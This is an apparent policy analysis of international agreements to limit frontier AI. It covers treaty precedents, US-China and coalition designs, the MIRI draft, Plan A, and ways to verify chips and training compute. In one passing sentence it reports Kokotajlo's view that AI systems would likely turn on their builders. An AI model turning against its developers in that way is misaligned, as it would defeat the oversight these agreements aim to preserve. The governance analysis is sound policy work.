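The war in Ukraine then showed how much the norm depended on states outside the treaty. Russia laid mines on a huge scale, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, a treaty member. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal because they feared a Russian attack. States far from Russia have stayed in the treaty, but the norm broke down among the members that most needed their neighbour to follow it.

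The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a harder test, because governments value nuclear weapons much more than mines. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it has been in force since 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and none has given up a warhead because of it. Its supporters hope to stigmatise the weapons over decades, so it is too early to call the strategy a failure. Some banks and pension funds have already stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons.

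A norm seems to spread most easily when the main powers can do without what it forbids. So an AI declaration by middle powers might discourage practices of modest value, such as releasing models without testing them first. It would be much less likely to stop the United States or China from training a system it considered decisive.

### Industry and the inspection of chemical and biological weapons

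Many commercial chemical plants handle substances that could be used to make nerve gas, so verifying a ban on it meant sending foreign inspectors into private factories. In the 1980s, the American industry's main trade association decided to help write the rules instead of fighting them, because it wanted to protect the industry's reputation and trade secrets.

In the late 1980s, more than a dozen governments organised trial inspections at chemical sites, with the cooperation of the companies that ran the sites. The trials showed which records inspectors needed and how a company could hide a confidential process while still proving that its plant made no weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes detailed rules on confidentiality and on what inspectors may see.

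The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gave the US chemical industry a reason to lobby its own government for ratification. When the Senate hesitated in 1997, the trade association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it entered into force.

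The convention that banned biological weapons in the 1970s did not provide for inspections. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. Several governments held trial visits, but the American pharmaceutical industry still opposed routine ones because inspectors might learn about valuable microbes and production methods. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and biodefence research. The other members could have gone ahead without the United States, as Canada had done on landmines, but chose not to.

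The industries' attitudes help to explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other failed, and so do technical differences between the weapons. A militarily useful stock of chemical weapons requires tonnes of material and particular ingredients, whereas a small culture of bacteria can grow into a large one within days, using equipment that also makes vaccines. The visits might therefore have been unreliable even if the pharmaceutical industry had cooperated. The George W. Bush administration was also sceptical of several other arms control agreements, and might have rejected the protocol whatever the companies thought.

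Large AI training runs resemble chemical production because they need big, specialised sites. A finished model is more like a microbial culture, since anyone who has a copy can make more. Trial inspections of data centres would be worth holding before negotiators draft an agreement, because they could reveal practical problems while companies can still help solve them.

### How far nine cases can go

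These cases suggest that a treaty needs some parties at the start and others only later. The Montreal Protocol began with the largest consumers of ozone-depleting chemicals, then offered other countries money and trade as reasons to join. The comprehensive test ban cannot take effect until every state on a list has ratified it, which lets the most reluctant states block it but gives them no reason to ratify. This is only one case, but any treaty with a similar list would be open to the same failure. In the INF Treaty and the Mine Ban Treaty, an absence that seemed tolerable at first became a problem when an outsider grew stronger or more threatening.

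The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention both have almost universal membership. Both restrict trade with non-members, and both had support from important companies. None of the nine treaties had trade restrictions without industry support, so these cases cannot show which mattered more for participation.

Negotiators also choose entry rules to suit the problem. Treaties between two governments enter into force quickly partly because governments tend to use that form when only two countries matter, so their speed does not prove that small groups would succeed elsewhere. The cases here probably make agreement look easier than it is, because only one of them, the biological weapons protocol, involves talks that collapsed before producing a text.

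Entry into force is a poor measure of a treaty's success. Nuclear testing has almost stopped even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is in force but has not reduced any country's arsenal.

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the nine treaties made a leading industry give up the product its future depended on, as a strict limit on AI training might. Chemical companies kept their legitimate products, CFCs were a minor business for their biggest producer, and the superpowers could still threaten each other without their intermediate-range missiles.

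## Would an agreement between the United States and China be enough?

The INF Treaty bound two governments and lasted three decades before a third country's missiles made it less worth saving. A limit on AI development that bound only the United States and China would probably lose its value much sooner, because developers elsewhere could catch up within a few years. Specialists disagree about whether the two countries should still begin alone.

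### How long before others catch up?

Nearly all the companies that train the most capable models are American or Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, while DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese developers. The best-known exception, Mistral in France, is much smaller. American firms also controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in October 2025, while China had about 15% and Europe about 5%.

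China is close behind the United States in AI development, and other countries are further back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A blogger's 2026 critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months, though the blogger is unsure whether it will grow. If both countries stopped and did nothing about the rest of the world, the MIRI researchers expect the next closest developer to catch up in "a couple of years".

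These are rough judgements, and open-weight models complicate them. A company in India or Brazil that downloads a leading Chinese model can use AI nearly as capable as China's best, but it still can't train models at that level.

How long a pact would last also depends on how fast outsiders progress once the leaders have stopped. An outsider that is *L* months behind and continues at a fraction *s* of the leaders' former pace will reach the level at which they stopped after *L*/*s* months. With a lag of 24 months, that takes two years at the old pace and four years at half of it. Outsiders may well slow down, because they learn from the leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, said in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too.

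However, an outsider may not become dangerous as soon as it catches up with today's best models. If a dangerous system is *D* months of ordinary progress beyond those models, the outsider needs (*L* + *D*)/*s* months to build it. With a lag of 24 months and a danger point 12 months ahead, an outsider progressing at the old pace would need three years rather than two. Nobody knows *D*, as the MIRI researchers acknowledge, so nobody can say whether the pact would provide three years of safety or ten.

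The number of outsiders also grows over time. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that, each year, improved algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, matching a model that only a giant company can train today would take a ninth of the computation in two years and less than a two-hundredth in five.

A pause therefore lasts only until the nearest capable outsider catches up, however many other states have joined. The estimates above imply very different results for different sets of members, if nobody denies outsiders chips and everyone outside keeps up the old pace:

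| Who stops | Nearest developers outside | Time before they reach the level at which members stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | China's | Six to eight months |
| The United States and its allies | China's | Six to eight months |
| The United States and China | Those of a third country | About two years |
| Middle powers alone | American and Chinese ones | None, since they are already ahead |
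| Every state | Secret projects | Depends on how well members can detect them |

By this measure, adding China to an American pause roughly triples the time gained, while adding Japan, Britain and the whole European Union gains no extra time. This is the simplest argument for starting with the United States and China.

### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The MIRI draft would put an Executive Council in charge of the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The council could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development, but the MIRI researchers want to keep it small so that few governments have to agree on rule changes. Ordinary membership would be open to as many countries as possible. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted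 uses. States that refused to join would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions. If they worked towards superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task), they would also face measures to disrupt that work.

The draft needs so many members because its limit on training runs is low. It bans runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so a thousand of them running at half speed would reach the limit in about 23 days. The United States and China could adopt such a limit by themselves, but many companies outside both countries could exceed it.

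The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, also begins with the two powers but lets development continue more slowly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. The plan is a year-by-year scenario in which the American government makes good decisions and other governments follow their own interests. *AI 2040*, the group's announcement, describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to the announcement, decisive action by the two governments would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

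Accounts of Plan A differ on the role of other countries. In Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they become observers with almost no vote, who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario but does not speak for the group, calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary. Rodriguez and Cox describe an agreement that eventually includes every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. The scenario itself, as quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is vaguer than either account. In it, countries end up banning whatever a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" considers unsafe. Under that rule, a country with no chips or AI developers could take part in the decision but would have little influence over it.

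Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, with no world regulator. The companies publish their research so that other governments can see what they are doing and object. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that the deal would create a central planner.

Alexander's view that other countries aren't strictly necessary is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's case for publishing research. Kokotajlo fears a monopoly on AI, so he wants published research to let companies in other countries catch up with the leaders. If they did, countries that could do little harm in 2031 could do a great deal by 2035. The agreement would then need the compliance of these countries, which might resent having gone years without a vote.

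Under *AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China would also need Canada and Mongolia to take part from early on. The plan puts new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia because of a worry that, if the deal collapsed, both powers would race again with far more chips than before. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that each power would expect its rival to seize these data centres if the deal ended, so it would destroy its own equipment first. The plan calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Canada would have to accept Chinese facilities and Mongolia American ones, and both countries would have to accept that they might become targets. The plan offers them money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy, but either could refuse.

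### How would two members settle a disagreement?

A council made up of only the United States and China has no third member to break a tie. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning new skills after its release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

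*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* concludes from this that Plan A is only half a deal. The plan specifies in detail how each side could cripple the other's computing but contains no procedure for settling a dispute before that point. The critique contrasts the plan with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures exist so that the stronger party does not simply prevail. The omission is also hard to repair, because a procedure that satisfies Washington will tend to displease Beijing, and giving other countries a deciding vote would worry both.

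One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better one. He argued that openness about research, combined with the threat to computing equipment, would already improve on the present situation, even if governments had to muddle through each case. In the interview, Kokotajlo likened the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, in which two mistrustful governments had staff in constant contact about who would do what. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side calling each other. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the wartime allies had a common enemy already attacking them.

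A default rule could partly replace a tiebreaker by settling what happens in a deadlock. Under the MIRI draft, a training run above the ceiling stays illegal until the council changes the rule, so a deadlock leaves the restriction in place. In Plan A's example, the Chinese company can apparently go ahead until both leaders agree to stop it, so a deadlock lets it continue. Two governments that expect frequent disagreements might find a default easier to negotiate than a voting system.

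The bargaining would also go well beyond safety. In the scenario, the participating countries limit growth in robot and computer production to a factor of four a year, and the United States has a cap of 80 million robots in 2032. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, predicts that this would be the hardest part to negotiate, because there is no obvious dividing line for the parties to converge on.

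### Containment and stalling

China's main fear is that a safety agreement would make American superiority permanent. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Beijing would see a deal that preserves the American lead as containment, while a deal that shares the lead would not get lasting political support in Washington. Even if both governments sincerely feared losing control of AI, they might still find no agreement that each would rather keep than break.

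Plan A expects China to sign because it would be behind. In its scenario, the United States has a significant lead in 2029 and more computing power to extend it, so an enforced agreement that kept the two countries level would suit Beijing. The critique doubts that Chinese leaders would see it this way. China produces more electric cars, batteries, industrial robots, rare earths and electricity than the United States, and a confident rising power would need a strong reason to accept some of the most invasive inspections in history. The author who replied conceded that the argument that a deal serves China's interests would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the party falling behind usually does.

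That reply works better for each country separately than for both at once. If the side that is behind wants a deal and the side ahead does not, a change in the lead only changes which one refuses. For a deal, both would have to be worried at the same time, either because neither knows who is ahead or because both fear the technology more than they fear each other. Kokotajlo relies on the second possibility, since he considers it more likely than not that, under current conditions, AI systems would turn on the people who built them, which gives even the leader a reason to stop.

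American fears mostly concern time and enforcement. The MIRI draft lists the loss of the American technological lead among its costs. Plan A involves a worldwide pause in training while the parties negotiate. An eight-month American lead could disappear in less than a year of talks if the United States paused and China only pretended to. This is a more specific form of the hawks' complaint about long talks. Both plans include inspections of data centres from the start to address this risk.

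Kokotajlo has since moved partly away from a simultaneous start, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would give up less of the American lead than it seems to if, as he argues, Chinese developers depend on American progress. Otherwise, the United States would have given up its best bargaining chip before the talks began. The safest version would be a short American limit that expired unless China adopted the same one.

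Inspections can reveal a violation without stopping it, and no higher authority can enforce an agreement between two powers. The MIRI draft relies on diplomacy and sanctions, and allows for stronger measures. Plan A relies on the threat to the data centres in Canada and Mongolia. But according to the critique, either side could carry out that threat for reasons unrelated to safety. China might decide that destroying everyone's AI chips would leave it ahead because its economy depended less on them. Chinese leaders might also fear an unstable American president. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air. Experts would probably disagree about whether there was an AI emergency, so each side could doubt the other's reasons for acting.

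The group behind Plan A does not expect it to succeed easily. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group puts the chance of something like the plan happening at 5–20%, while Friedman cites individual estimates of 3–15%. Friedman also cites the group's estimate that an agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That is equivalent to a steady risk of a little over 6% a year.

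Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates how much a late collapse of the deal could speed up AI progress. It projects that the world's total computing power will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. The improvement would therefore be 25 times faster (5 × 5) by 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040. A process that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040. Destroying the new data centres would prevent much of this, which is why the scenario needs Canada and Mongolia, but it would not undo the better algorithms that companies had published in the meantime.

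### Could the United States begin with its allies?

A coalition of friendly governments avoids the problem of trusting China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes an economic case for one. It argues that no single democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, but a group could combine its land, electricity, capital and supply chains. In Carnegie's financial model, a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on its servers. An ally that approves projects quickly therefore has something valuable to offer.

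The United States has already made some separate arrangements with other countries. The Atlantic Council lists an AI partnership with India, which includes "pro-innovation regulation", and a framework agreement with Japan that partly concerns critical materials. These are agreements to build and sell AI, and they would need different terms to impose any limits.

An obvious objection to a coalition without China is that its members would lose their lead within months if they stopped training dangerous models, and they would know this when they signed. The coalition would also confirm China's suspicion that safety is a pretext for containment, which could make a later agreement harder.

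Supporters can answer that the coalition would have leverage that the United States alone lacks. Its members supply most of the chips and many of the machines that make them, so they could slow China's progress as well as their own. They could also agree on testing standards first, among governments that already share secrets, and then offer China a finished text that had worked in practice. How far control of chips could replace China's consent depends on the supply chain. But China could also put pressure on the coalition, because it leads in rare earths, transformers and power plants, which the coalition needs for its data centres.

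An agreement among allies seems most useful for exchanging information and setting common rules on model releases, because members benefit from these even if China stays out. It could be a first step toward limiting frontier AI development, but it would be a poor final arrangement because the most capable country outside it would also be the least inclined to follow it.

### The case for including everyone

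Many developing countries share the complaint behind Cai Cuihong's warning that AI governance must not become a closed club. A United Nations advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Their governments want a say in rules that will affect them, as well as computing power, training and access to models. An agreement between only the United States and China could easily restrict that access before these countries gain it.

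There is also a safety argument for universal membership. If any developer anywhere could cause a catastrophe, rules that bind only some countries are incomplete. The MIRI researchers agree, and want an agreement that covers the whole world. They differ from Cai mainly about who should write the rules. In their draft, two governments write the rules and other countries join later. A universal process would let those countries negotiate before the text was final.

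Chinese institutions do not always choose between cooperation with the United States and a universal approach. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, for example, describes China and the United States as the two major AI powers and argues that they should work together, but also that AI should serve the whole international community. A government can call for universal membership at the UN and still prefer to settle the important questions with the United States.

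Negotiations among all countries are slow, and a few reluctant states can hold up the rest, as happened with the test ban treaty. AI makes delay more harmful, because a five-year negotiation could finish after the models it was meant to regulate had spread. Mutual checking would also take more work as more countries joined. If every country regulates its own companies and every other country checks the result, two members form one pair, ten form 45 and a hundred form 4,950. Research that everyone can read would reduce the work of checking, but it wouldn't settle the disagreements that followed.

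Supporters of universality can reply that membership and voting power are separate. In a council of the United States, China and nine other states, neither power would join under simple majority voting, because the nine could outvote them both. Requiring the consent of both powers and at least five of the other nine would let each power keep its veto and let the others block a deal made at their expense. Similarly, contested decisions in the Montreal Protocol's fund need support from both its developing and its industrialised members.

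Such a rule adds a third way to reach deadlock, so it would suit decisions about sharing benefits or relaxing a limit better than emergencies. The United States and China could keep the power to halt a dangerous training run alone, at least in their own countries, and accept a wider vote on who gets access to chips and models afterwards. This would meet part of the developing countries' complaint without making every safety decision wait for them. Those countries might still reject it, since it leaves the first limits to the same two governments.

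### What could middle powers do first?

Some researchers want countries other than the United States and China to act without waiting to be invited. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from the University of Oxford, argues that "AI bridge powers" could pool their computing capacity and build competitive frontier models within a few years. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left years ago for American companies, so the plan depends on persuading many of them to return. The paper also predicts that keeping up as the frontier advances would take much more investment.

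The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* gives the European Union similar advice. It suggests partnering with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, and creating a jointly governed laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. It also proposes promoting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a worldwide minimum standard, since OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have already signed it. For this last proposal, middle powers would rely on access to their markets and wouldn't need to build anything.

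Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more cautious. It concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology and should not cut themselves off from useful partnerships, but that they need enough capacity and choice of suppliers to keep dependence from becoming subordination. It identifies AI for industry and machines as their most realistic opportunity, since many of them have strong manufacturers in that area.

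A joint frontier laboratory could undermine the agreement its supporters hope to influence. The two-year gap before outsiders caught up with a paused United States and China exists because no third country is close. If the bridge powers' laboratory succeeded, that gap would shrink or vanish. Catching up would also be easier during a pause, since the frontier would no longer be moving. The United States and China would then have to bring the bridge powers in before agreeing to stop.

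This is partly what the bridge powers want. A government with a capable laboratory could insist on a seat in the negotiations, while one without might end up as an observer, however good its argument. The bridge powers could reduce the danger by committing in advance to join any verified limit that both leaders accepted, and by building a laboratory for safety research before trying to match the best models. This commitment would constrain them little if no agreement ever came, and would give Washington and Beijing one less reason to refuse an agreement. But it might be hard to keep after governments had spent billions on catching up.

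Brokering takes fewer resources, and Britain managed it at Bletchley in 2023. The two governments currently talk directly and neither has asked for a mediator, but a broker would matter more if they stopped talking, as they did on climate change in 2022. A third government could then keep technical contacts open or pass on a warning about an AI incident. It would need the trust of both sides and staff who could understand the warning. Trust would be harder to secure than expertise, because most middle powers have closer security ties to Washington than to Beijing.

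## How do verification and control of chips decide who must take part?

To verify a limit on AI training, each party must be able to establish where the others' AI chips are, what those chips compute, and whether research that the agreement restricts is continuing. This requires far more knowledge than passing a warning between Washington and Beijing, which a middle power could do without knowing much about either country's data centres. Governments can learn some of what they need on their own, but for the rest they need the consent of whoever holds the evidence, or of a government that can compel disclosure.

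Limits on computing are easier to check than limits on what a model can do, because inspectors can count operations without understanding the model. Even full access to a model's parameters may not reveal why it gives a particular answer (Tran, 2026, *Brokerage in the Black Box*).

### Where the chips are

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two ordinary AI servers. Running at half their peak speed, they would take about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations per training run. The threshold leaves a wide safety margin, but it would affect many universities and medium-sized companies, so nearly every government would have to enforce it at home.

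New chips are fairly easy to track. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* names Nvidia and Huawei among the few companies that can design AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few that can make them. These companies' records show how many chips they produced and who first bought them. Under Plan A, factories and buyers would have to register with their governments and admit inspectors, and buyers would need permission to resell the chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

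The United States already requires some of this evidence. The same post by Alexander reports that rules from January 2026 make chipmakers check their customers' identities and prove that those customers check their own customers. The rules accompanied a plan to sell certain chips to China.

Chips already in use are harder to account for than new ones. New chips will soon greatly outnumber them, but the MIRI draft argues that old chips must still be tracked because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. It proposes finding them through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Outsiders can find the largest sites without anyone's consent, because these use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Finding smaller sites requires the host government's help. The MIRI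 researchers reject purely voluntary declarations because each power would assume the other was hiding some chips.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a search could find 98.5% of existing chips. This figure is a forecast, though it is sometimes mistaken for a target, and nobody has carried out the search.

Owners of phones and laptops do not need to take part for now. Plan A's calculations suggest that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, Plan A would consider limiting production or redesigning the chips, and device makers would then have to take part too.

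### What half a million uncounted chips could do

Suppose 500,000 H100-equivalents remain outside an agreement. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and a large training run might use 40% of that. Together they would perform 500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, they could repeat a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and would pass the MIRI ceiling in less than an hour and a half.

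If the world had 50 million H100-equivalents, half a million chips would be 1% of the total, less than the 1.5% that the AI Futures Project expects a search to miss.

However, a project with so few chips could not keep up as frontier AI advances. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) considers a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations possible by 2030, which would take the same chips about 32 years. The AI Futures Project similarly calculates that a country secretly using the missing 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate depends on how much the secret project could learn from others. Under Plan A, companies publish their research, so the secret project would also benefit from better algorithms.

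The missing chips therefore matter most if the danger begins near the level of today's best models. In that case, a single country or company with half a million unmonitored chips would have to join the agreement. If the danger begins only with much more capable models, the agreement might work without that party for some years, provided algorithms don't improve too quickly.

### What the chips compute

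Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish training from inference, which is the running of a finished model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification, based on the chips themselves, on equipment outside them and on personnel. The methods it examines need different people's cooperation:

- **Workload certificates.** The chip produces a signed record of what it has run. Its designer has to build this function in and protect it from tampering.
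- **Network taps.** A device records traffic between chips, which exchange much more data when thousands of them train one model than in most other uses. The data centre's operator has to let inspectors install it.
- **Partial re-execution.** Inspectors choose parts of a declared computation at random, repeat them on machines they trust and compare the results. The developer has to make its code and data available, at least inside a sealed facility.
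- **Analog sensors.** Measurements such as power consumption give a rough estimate of how hard the chips are working. They reveal few secrets, but they also say little about what the work is for.

Re-execution can take little compute. If 1% of the steps in a declared computation are false and inspectors repeat 300 steps chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false step (1 − 0.99^300). This only tests what the operator has declared, so inspectors also need a way to confirm that the declaration covers all the chips' working time. Rounding can make the repeated result differ slightly from the original even when the operator has been honest, which is one reason researchers are working on exact replication.

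Belfield describes a method that reveals less, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation.

Meters, company records and inspectors with physical access are already available, but nobody has built tamper-resistant monitoring that two hostile governments would both trust. The MIRI researchers would start with inspectors who have continuous access to the chips, and say that remote methods are at an early stage. Alexander expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one or two years. He has recommended grants to organisations building it, which may make him well informed but also gives him a reason to be hopeful.

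This step therefore needs the consent of operators, developers and host states, and later of chip designers. Under Plan A, host states would have to accept more than inspections, because either the United States or China would eventually be able to halt the chips in any data centre. A host state such as Brazil or India might accept foreign inspectors but still refuse to let a foreign government switch off computers on Brazilian or Indian soil.

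Delay could increase the number of parties whose compliance matters. The MIRI draft focuses on training because it assumes that nobody has yet built a catastrophically dangerous model. If one already existed, the agreement would also have to control inference, and anyone with a copy of the model and enough chips to run it would need to comply.

### Whether restricted research continues

Better algorithms can undo a limit on chips. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, the threshold of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same assurance. Progress can also come suddenly. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore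 bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes verification harder.

The evidence for this step is mostly what people know. The MIRI researchers think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they propose interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work, none of which needs new technology. But the US and Chinese governments would have to let foreign officials question their scientists, and not punish those who answered honestly. The interviews would be worthless if a government treated honest answers as a betrayal of state secrets.

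Training runs can provide indirect evidence of forbidden research. Under the draft, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval, and inspectors check that they use only permitted methods. A new method would suggest that someone had continued the research. This arrangement has a small gap, because sixteen unmonitored chips at half speed could pass 10^22 operations in about two weeks. For runs of that size, the authorities would depend partly on the owner to ask for approval.

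Plan A would make companies publish their research findings, so no one would need to prove that research has stopped. The operator of each data centre that trains models would also enter basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database. The plan would therefore mainly need the consent of companies, which would have to give up trade secrets. It would also ban training new open-weight models after 2030, so China would have to restrain companies that now compete by giving their models away.

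### Leverage along the supply chain

The countries that supply AI chips can offer access to those chips as a reward for joining an agreement, or withhold it as a penalty for staying out. Belfield notes that each of the goods controlled by the main nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

| Place | What it contributes | Main limit on its leverage |
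|---|---|---|
| United States | Most leading chip designs, and licence rules that extend to foreign-made chips | China designs and makes chips of its own |
| Taiwan | Most production of advanced AI chips, by TSMC | It cannot recall chips already sold |
| Netherlands | The only maker, ASML, of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips | Buyers already have many machines |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need, from SK Hynix and Samsung | The American company Micron also makes it |
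| Japan | Specialised chemicals and several kinds of manufacturing equipment | Its suppliers also depend on foreign customers |
| States that host data centres | Sites, electricity and legal access for inspectors | They need foreign chips, and operators can build elsewhere |

To deny chips to an outsider, a coalition needs all the suppliers at one essential step, but not every country in the table. The Netherlands alone could prevent a newcomer from buying the machines for making the most advanced chips, whereas an embargo on memory would need at least South Korea and the United States. Verification requires more cooperation, because inspectors need production records from every factory that makes AI chips, including those in China.

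Getting cooperation from the places that make the chips, other than the United States and China, is harder than *Introducing Plan A* suggests when it describes them as "client states kept on very short leashes". The Netherlands and Japan took months to agree to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China after the United States introduced its own controls in October 2022, and their companies had valuable Chinese customers to lose. Under a verified limit, suppliers would have to accept inspections as well as export controls.

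Control of the supply chain could not replace China's consent either. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access to foreign data centres could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If so, cutting off that access would still leave China with about three-quarters of its capacity in 2026. Suppliers could slow the growth of that capacity, but only China can admit inspectors to data centres on its territory.

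### The American licence rule of November 2026

The United States is already using its leverage over states that host data centres. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses such exports, and Chinese companies have rented computing power elsewhere. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips.

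BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. It also requires licences for exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict its imports or make chips harder for it to obtain.

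The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It also applies to data centres that begin serving Chinese customers after receiving the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Centres that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work between them.

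The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that BIS uses for chips. TechCrunch estimated that this equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than fifty years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, but about 39 days to reach the MIRI ceiling. The threshold is therefore low enough to obstruct the largest training runs but far too high to enforce the MIRI limit.

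The rule lets the US act without a treaty, because a Malaysian data centre that wants Nvidia's chips has to satisfy BIS whether or not Malaysia has agreed to anything. But the information goes to the US government, and China is unlikely to accept an American agency's word about what Chinese or American companies are doing in Malaysia. For mutual verification, Malaysia would have to admit inspectors both powers trust. Malaysia's own records could help, since its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA.

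Belfield proposes a multilateral version, in which states could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would begin with a register that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits, and later rely on features built into the chips. Host states would have a reason to cooperate, because membership would give them chips as well as obligations. This incentive would be weaker for China, which has its own chip industry and might see the agreement as another export control. Belfield also accepts that the approach would be much less attractive if frontier training no longer needed such large concentrations of chips.

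Tran suggests that middle powers could certify compliance when the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI, and studies South Korea, Singapore and India as possible intermediaries. Each could struggle to win both sides' trust. BIS has just listed Singapore as a diversion risk, South Korea is an American ally that supplies the memory for AI chips, and India has its own disputes with China. A team from several such countries might be more acceptable than any one of them.

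### How an agreement could bind Taiwan

An agreement to track new chips would need Taiwan's cooperation more than almost any other government's, except those of the United States and China. Taiwan has no seat in the United Nations, and China, which claims the island, would object to a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state.

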